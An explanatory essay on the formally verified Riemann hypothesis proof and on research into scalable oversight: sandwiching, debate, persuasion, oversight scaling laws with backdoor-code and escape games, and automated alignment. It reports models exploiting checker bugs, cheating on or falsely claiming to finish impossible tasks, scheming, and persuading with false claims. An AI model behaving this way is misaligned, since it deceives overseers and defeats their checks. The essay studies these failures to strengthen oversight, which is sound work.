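The third was missing when David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at 1, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so people fill such gaps with arbitrary values, such as 0 for 1/0. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) explains that the value of ζ(1) followed from arbitrary choices in earlier definitions. Nobody had chosen it directly, and at first nobody knew what it was. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out that it might be 0. In that case 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would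 be false.

Loeffler and Stoll then worked out the value, which is about −0.977. The third condition therefore makes no difference, although it is now part of the statement. But if the value had been 0 and the condition had been left out, anyone could have disproved the formal statement in a few lines. Lean would have correctly accepted the disproof, because every step would have been valid. Someone who read only the theorem's name would have concluded that the Riemann hypothesis was false.

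Buzzard gives a simpler example of the same kind. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but it is easy to write a Lean version that also allows 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions were new, so fewer people had examined them. One covers only zeros whose real part is *greater than* 0 and less than 1. To see why this matters, we can keep only the odd terms of the zeta function, which gives one of the *L*-functions:

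1 + 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* + … = (1 − 1/2^*s*) × ζ(*s*)

The bracket is zero whenever 2^*s* = 1, which happens at infinitely many complex numbers *s* with real part 0. If Alpöge's files had said "at least 0", the statement would have been false and so unprovable.

A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof will still go through. If a typing error required *s* to have a real part both above and below ½, no number would meet the conditions, and the theorem would be easy to prove because it applied to nothing. A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than people assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Buzzard's Xena post, in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the Lean code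 listed with a paper could easily have thought so.

The twenty lines also use terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere, such as the zeta function. A reader has to trust those definitions or look them up. Loeffler and Stoll used their definitions to prove well-known facts, including ζ(2) = π²/6, and a wrong definition would probably have made some of these proofs impossible.

For other theorems, people have far more to read. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. When Buzzard discussed it in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. If the list had left out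 a group, the theorem would have been false.

### Mistakes in the checkers

People who accept the theorem also have to trust the programs that checked it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this became a concern in the months before the release. For years, people had found very few bugs that would let Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a number turned up in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI system told to prove something difficult might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen one do this unless somebody asked it to.

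The usual precaution is to run several checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. As with expert advisers, how much this helps depends on how independent they are. Different people wrote the checkers, so they are unlikely to contain the same programming mistake. But they all apply the rules of Lean's logic, and if those rules allowed someone to prove a contradiction, every checker could accept it.

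Breitner therefore wanted a checker that was itself proved correct. He interpreted every expression in Lean as a set, as in ordinary set theory. If a checker replaces one expression with another, such as 2 + 2 with 4, both must stand for the same set. His first attempt, which he began with Claude in July, justified every step this way while it checked a proof, and was too slow. His later checker, con-leche, the one that took three minutes on Sutherland's computer, comes with a single proof that covers everything it could accept. If set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche cannot accept a false theorem.

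Another program has to check the proof about con-leche, and all these programs run on physical machines that can fail, so Tymoczko was right that some of the evidence is empirical. But for the Riemann proof to be wrong, several programs by different people, one of them with its own proof of correctness, would all have to fail on the same file, and no human referee has given comparable assurance about a long proof.

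### Two weeks of explanations

On the day of the release, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki began to map the argument in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He divided it into one very hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians already understood well.

The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the primes up to *x*, minus the value we would expect. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, this difference would swing up and down by amounts of roughly *x*^0.6. The hard part of the proof shows that, over certain long stretches of numbers, a combination of such differences never rises above

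*x*^(½ + 9ε),

where we can make ε as small as we like. With ε = 0.01 the limit is *x*^0.59. For large enough *x*, swings of size *x*^0.6 would exceed it, so there is no such zero. The same reasoning rules out every real part above ½. Apart from the trivial ones, the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around ½, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

This explains why the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but not why the estimate is true. The proof of the estimate uses a lot of advanced number theory, including long chains of *theta lifts*, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another.

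*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the proof for the zeta function. Rubinstein wrote it with three AI systems, and it was 164 pages long by 21 November and 265 by the next day. It derives the hypothesis from the main estimate and reduces that estimate to 13 further claims, none of which it fully proves. A few days after the release, Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

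On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a new version of the whole proof in about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one in about 300,000. By the next day the shorter version had passed Rubinstein's checks with six different kernels. At five seconds a line, reading the shorter version would take about two weeks instead of eight years, so a patient expert could perhaps survey the whole proof, which nobody could do before.

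By 30 November Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola, working with Claude, had written a 73-page account that lists the steps accepted without verification. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported three days later.

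The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) presented a short derivation that needs the prime sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. These values are enough to reveal any zero with a real part above ½. But Holtz states that she does not derive the bound on the sum.

Twelve days after the release, mathematicians could explain how the hypothesis follows from the estimate and name the areas of mathematics the estimate draws on. None of these accounts gave a complete proof of the estimate that a person could read.

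### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that what Alpöge released lacks something a proof should have. They argue that proofs have a special status because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can work through a proof alone and see that it is right. For that, the proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas.

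Alpöge's proof meets part of this demand. Anyone can run the checkers, so nobody has to take his word, or Claude's, that the theorem is true. People still have to trust the checkers, much as they trust a calculator to multiply two long numbers. But they don't gain any insight into the primes, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that proofs have usually provided insight.

But proofs that people can follow are often wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same result, written without AI. Readers could follow much more of it than of Alpöge's proof, which was correct. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it did not prove the theorem.

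For many purposes it is enough that a theorem is true. Hales writes that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. In 1976, Gary Miller described a test for whether a number *n* is prime that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that 2(ln *n*)² quick calculations are always enough, or about 106,000 for a number with 100 digits. If the hypothesis is true, people can rely on this test without knowing why it is true.

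Fukui thinks that once people have agreed on a formal statement, they no longer need referees to decide whether a proof of it is correct, but they still have to choose the right statement beforehand and understand afterwards why it is true. This seems to describe November 2026 better than either "empty triumph" or the idea that correctness is all that matters. The Lean community checked the proof in a day, but mathematicians were still trying to grasp it two weeks later.

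Three months before the release, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. When proofs were scarce, mathematicians could give most of the credit to whoever found one first, because the other stages usually followed. AI speeds up the first two stages far more than the rest, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can explain and absorb them. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganising what others have found.

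Tao also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He accepts that a formal proof establishes that a theorem is true, so he is not calling such proofs doubtful. However, a strict version of his rule would have stopped Alpöge from releasing the Riemann proof before he could explain it himself, and that release let other people shorten the proof and begin to explain it within days. Alpöge arguably still followed the rule, since he published the code but no paper.

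AI systems now also do much of the work of explaining proofs, including most of the drafting of Rubinstein's guide and Adriazola's account. Tao calls their record as explainers decidedly mixed, because they tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. He also worries about explanations that are too smooth. When people write up a proof, the places where they struggled usually show, and readers learn from this where to slow down. Lean cannot check an explanation in English, so if an AI system wrongly explained why the estimate holds, the theorem would be no less certain, but readers might believe they understood it when they did not.

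## What happens when people judge stronger AI systems

To find out how often people accept wrong answers from a system that knows more than they do, researchers need questions whose answers are already known. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments using tasks at which an AI model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. Cotra called this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

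Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and could question the model in a chat window but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is too little time to read a story. The results cover only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had beaten the model without help.

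| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants scored about 10 points higher than they would have by accepting all the model's answers, even with the best prompting. But they were overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote had 99% confidence, they were right only 81% of the time.

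### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that longer conversations were associated with wrong answers. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Harder questions may have taken longer to discuss, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which takes no skill at judging the model.

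A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. Suppose people either know an answer or pick one of the four options at random. To score 57% alone, they must know 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × ¼ ≈ 0.57. If they defer on the other questions, and the model gets 57% of those right, they will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what the participants scored. So deference could explain the whole result for the exam questions, although this does not prove that it does. The same calculation for the stories gives only 72%, compared with the actual 76.8%. There, participants could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the text, which is a real check.

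If people did well on the exam because they knew things the model didn't, their advantage will shrink as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its original answer every time.

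People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, but incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right. In 20 of the 72, people were lucky because the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to several questions. Catching contradictions would not work against a model whose false claims were consistent.

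Overruling a model helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and this becomes harder as models improve. Suppose a judge catches half of a model's mistakes on questions with two options. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge will do better than by always accepting the model's answer as long as they reject fewer than 1 in 6 of its right answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, they must reject fewer than 1 in 38.

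In the second study, people had more time and could use the internet, though not other AI systems. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one for about 20 minutes. Before the research, they saw an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

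Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did any harm, but the best scores show that some non-experts with a search engine could answer most of the questions correctly.

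People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people who confirm one of them may become more confident in the conclusion without testing it.

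Both studies used simple methods and questions with only two options. Experts also thought that only about 40% of the items on GPT-4's lists were likely to help. In the final version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues say we can conclude little from their results about whether scalable oversight can work in general. But they cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that found a similar pattern. When the AI system was better than the people at a task, the two together usually did worse than the system alone.

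### Persuasion without accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that were trying to persuade people, unlike the model in the studies above. It compared them with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

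The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Professional canvassers moved it 5.9 points less than the AI systems. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

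The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted one. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

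False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05), and people felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less so, which shows that a persuasive system can be accurate. But people could not judge a system's accuracy by how convincing it was or how much they seemed to learn from it.

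The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading matters less for oversight, because an overseer often decides straight after reading an argument.

Like agreement between experts, a judge being convinced by an adviser is evidence that the adviser is right only if it happens more often when the adviser is right than when it is wrong. Suppose one adviser convinces a judge 80% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. Convincing the judge then multiplies the odds that it is right by only 80/75, or about 1.07. A second adviser convinces the judge 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. It is less persuasive, but the odds that it is right triple when it convinces the judge. If an adviser nearly always convinces a judge, the judge is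 in effect deferring to it, however many questions the judge asks.

### Debates about a hidden story

In a debate, an opponent can point out when an adviser is wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but their overall score was not significantly higher.

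*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate. Human judges answered questions about a story they could not read. They heard from either two debaters who could read it and argued for different answers, or a single adviser who could read it and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with a single human adviser. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the mistakes with a single adviser came from advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. When AI systems took the same roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, which is not a significant difference.

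In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and tested both human and model judges. Debate again beat a single adviser. In one comparison, judges were 75.6% accurate with debate, while an expert judge was 92.5% accurate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasive models had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer. More skilled single advisers made the judges less accurate.

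*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with weaker models and added tasks such as mathematics and programming. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it beat letting the judge answer alone only on some tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested disputed factual claims and also found debate better than a single adviser, for both human and model judges. With debate, ordinary model judges were right about 70% of the time, much like the human judges.

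In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a judge who always deferred to a single adviser would score 50%, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues used the same rule and admit that it probably makes a single adviser easy to beat. An adviser who could choose which answer to defend would be right much more often. Debate is useful when the judge cannot assume that the adviser is honest. With an honest adviser who had read the story carefully, the judge would probably do better to accept the adviser's answer than to hold a debate, since Michael and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score on their questions was 92.5%.

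In most of these early experiments, judges were at a disadvantage because they had not read the story, not because they reasoned less well than the debaters. They could understand a quotation as well as anyone, so a debater could often settle a dispute by quoting the right sentence. Seeing more of a proof helps much less when the judge cannot follow it. The experiments therefore show that debate can reveal information hidden from the judge, but they provide little evidence about whether judges can assess reasoning that is better than their own.

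### Debate with nothing hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the hidden text. All the participants were AI models. A stronger model solved a problem and defended its solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, the solution and the defence, judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic first decided whether it agreed with the solution and then argued for its view.

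They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. The scoring gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by accepting everything. In three of the pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when they heard only from the solver. These judges accepted wrong solutions less often and rejected right ones about as often. In the other two pairs, debate made no significant difference.

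Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In one pair where debate didn't help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because there were only five pairs, these two conditions are a plausible explanation but not an established rule. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no difference.

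The solvers were right 60–74% of the time, so a judge who always deferred to them would have been right equally often but would never have caught a mistake. When the same strong models judged solutions instead of producing them, they were right 76–91% of the time. In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores with debate were within 3 points of the critic's, so an overseer would have done about as well by deferring to the critic. But the critics were free to say which side they thought was right. The judge's own checking would matter much more if the critic lied, a case Elasky and colleagues did not test.

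### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had AI models play games in which a guard tries to stop an attacker, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings work like those in chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the attacker's is *H*, the guard wins with probability

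1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They proposed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn.

They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 is sure to win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then reach 21. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals. The weakest models played badly, and stronger models played steadily better until they found this strategy, after which further intelligence did not help.

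On the sloping part of the line, the guard's chance of winning falls along an S-shaped curve as the gap grows. Suppose a guard has 200 more points of skill than an attacker of equal general ability, and the attacker gains one point of skill for each extra point of general ability.

| Capability gap | Guard wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 400 | 24% |
| 800 | 3% |

If attackers stop improving, the guard's chance of winning stops falling. Overseers should therefore look for tasks where extra ability helps the guard more than the attacker.

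Engels and colleagues studied four games, and the lines had different slopes in each:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. Extra ability helped the villagers more than the killer.
- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a fault in a program and the guard looks for it. Extra ability helped the attacker more, mainly because abler models more often produced a fault that worked, not because they hid it better.
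- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. Abler monitors did better, but abler attackers hardly did.
- In Debate, the guard is the judge. Abler judges did better, but abler debaters were no better at misleading them.

They used the fitted lines to estimate the guard's chance of success when the attacker is 400 points more able: 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would get by tossing a coin. In Backdoor Code, a guard who deferred to the attacker would approve every faulty program, so 10% is better than deferring but far too low to rely on.

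These estimates already account for the best use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one big step, but all of them have to succeed, so four steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 66% of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent, so a weakness shared by all the models could make a chain less reliable than calculated.

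More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, which would be good news if the result held for harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the questions was the same at every level of ability. The more capable judges may have done better because they already knew the answers, rather than because they were better at assessing the arguments.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

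Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but several experts may each know part of the answer. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements.

Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each. For every question, we choose one specialist at random and ask whether their option is correct. If they say yes, we have the answer. If they say no, we know one option that is wrong, and we check whether the model chose it. A model that is right never chooses an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. A model that is wrong has chosen one of three wrong options, so it has a one in three chance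 of having chosen the one we asked about. If the model chose the ruled-out option on 10% of these questions, it was probably wrong on three times as many, so its accuracy is about 70%. With *K* options, the estimate is

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × (share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option).

This needs more judgements than marking with full answers. To match the precision of *n* full answers for a model whose accuracy is *A*, we need *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) judgements that only rule out an option. That is about four times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Specialists' mistakes also have a larger effect when there are more options. Each percentage point of error in the share changes the estimate by three points with four options and 15 points with 16.

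Yin and colleagues tested the method on AI models, but they generated the judgements from answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so the judgements contained no human mistakes. On summaries of medical papers, the estimate from ruled-out options was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, that estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers, and it varied widely between runs. Combining the two kinds of judgement usually gave steadier estimates than either alone. Yin and colleagues also used the ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones.

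With this method, an overseer can learn how often deferring to a model will lead to a wrong answer, but not which answers are wrong. The method also works only if the possible answers form a fixed list, exactly one of them is correct, and each has a specialist who can recognise when it is wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could fit this form. For example, when a large piece of software fails, the engineers responsible for each part might be able to rule out their own part as the source of the fault.

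## Overseeing AI work that has no reliable check

Lean confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can confirm that a research direction deserves ten years of funding, that a long-term plan is wise, or that a new AI model is safe to use. People have to judge such work themselves, and AI systems are producing more of it.

Developers hope to have AI systems do much of the research on AI safety. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) outline a typical plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. People and AI agents study whether the next model is safe, and use their evidence to estimate the probability that it is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could confidently deploy a dangerous model even if the agents doing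 the research are not scheming.

### The argument that human oversight fails

Bowkis and colleagues call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, because human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. In general form, the argument is:

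1. Some important AI work consists of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. AI systems that learn from this judgement will make mistakes that people do not notice.
3. Nothing else will reveal these mistakes before they do serious harm.
4. So people will sometimes approve work that contains serious mistakes, and be confident that it is right.

Safety research seems to depend on fuzzy tasks that people do badly. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so they test its honesty in artificial situations or study weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the powerful model and combine many results into one estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good,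 so some of them must be misjudging it.

Bowkis and colleagues also give an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, with little evidence, that light travels through a medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Experts can all be wrong together, but here later work corrected them, and their mistake did no great harm in the meantime.

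The claim that nothing will reveal the mistakes in time is therefore true only of some decisions. A city that follows a bad thirty-year transport plan will notice the traffic and can change the plan. The argument is strongest where the first serious mistake could be irreversible, as when a developer wrongly concludes that a very powerful model is safe.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Human researchers also make mistakes that their reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find, and add that reviewers will have far more work to check.

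One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes that people catch and leaves the others. Suppose a system's reports contain 100 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 91 of the 110, or 83%. Now suppose training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, which leaves 10 obvious and 9 subtle ones. Reviewers will catch about 10 of these 19. If they think they still catch 83%, they will expect about 2 mistakes to remain, but about 9 will. The reports have improved, since reviewers used to miss 19 mistakes, but reviewers now have too much confidence in their reviews. Training can do even worse by making wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found.

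AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent that writes a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Any reviewer would understand this problem at once, but might not think to look for it. Reviewers can add such mistakes to a checklist once somebody finds them, so new kinds of mistakes are the most worrying.

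Third, the case for a very advanced model's safety may use concepts that people cannot understand. Developers could refuse to accept any argument they do not understand, just as Christiano would reject any program that does not obviously halt. This would protect them from bad arguments, but it would also rule out good ones, and a competitor might not be so careful.

Finally, like experts who learned from the same teacher, AI systems with similar training may share mistakes. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would all be misleading if it were false. If the theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least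 5%.

Finding every connection of this kind is hard. Suppose we toss two coins and write down the first result, the second result and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help us guess either of the others, but knowing any two lets us work out the third. Someone who compared studies two at a time could miss a similar connection among three.

There is some evidence that AI systems share more mistakes with one another than with people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same safety-related questions. Errors correlated at 0.60 between two models from different companies and at 0.41 between people and models. Copies of one model would presumably be even more alike.

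Current models also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. The testers could catch this easily because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would not have had that knowledge with a fuzzy task.

### Judging the process as well as the result

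Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because people can judge both a piece of work and the process that produced it. A reader who cannot check a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how. Researchers who review a colleague's paper usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get things right. They can get similar evidence about an AI system by studying how it behaves in many situations and examining its internal workings.

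He also thinks that some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. He distinguishes three kinds of research:

- In some research, success means improving a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests.
- Normal science, such as most biology, requires more judgement, but researchers can test an interpretation by making predictions and running new experiments. Much alignment research is like this.
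- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall argument that a model is safe, people can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer.

Carlsmith admits that people have a poor record of judging conceptual research. He therefore proposes automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways to judge conceptual work. With thousands of AI researchers as good as the best human ones, people could test many versions of debate, study how a model's behaviour on easy questions carries over to hard ones, and build better tools for looking inside models. Companies also need to evaluate AI work in medicine and product design, so he expects a lot of money to go into evaluation methods, although it may come too late for safety research.

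Bowkis and colleagues reply that people cannot directly measure how well a system's abilities carry over to a task if they cannot judge its performance on that task. Suppose researchers want a system to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check those predictions. But if those tests do not measure honesty, the system may become very good at predicting their results without learning anything useful about honesty.

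An adviser's track record supports trust in uncheckable answers only if the adviser produces them in the same way as the answers that were checked. The same problem arises here, but people can at least study how well abilities carry over in cases where somebody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems the notes from finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and seeing whether they reach the right conclusions. They also suggest sandwiching experiments. If a method for judging AI work kept succeeding as the tasks in these experiments became harder, people would have some reason to trust it on slightly harder tasks that nobody could check.

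They would have less reason to trust it on much harder ones. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody divided it into small tasks and AI systems debated each point. Human string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman research. He is hopeful mainly because he wants AI researchers only as good as the best human ones, and those AIs could then help with whatever comes next. He also sets scheming aside for much of his argument, because a scheming model could behave well whenever people were studying it.

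### A vault that people see only through a camera

People could judge an AI system's work much more easily if they could ask the system what it knows and rely on the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the example of a vault that protects a diamond to explain why this is difficult.

An AI system operates the vault's many devices, and people watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions that lead to video people will like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them only by the predicted video. But a thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. People would approve that video, and the system would not favor a plan that actually protects the diamond.

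To predict correctly what the camera will show after the tampering, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering in some way. In that sense it knows that the diamond is gone. This knowledge is called latent because nothing in the video reveals it. Anyone can understand the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?", but people can't tell the answer from the video.

A natural approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions using what the predictor has inferred. People can train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. But two very different kinds of reporter could do well in training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's inferences into words. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video and seeing the list of actions.

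| What happens | A person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

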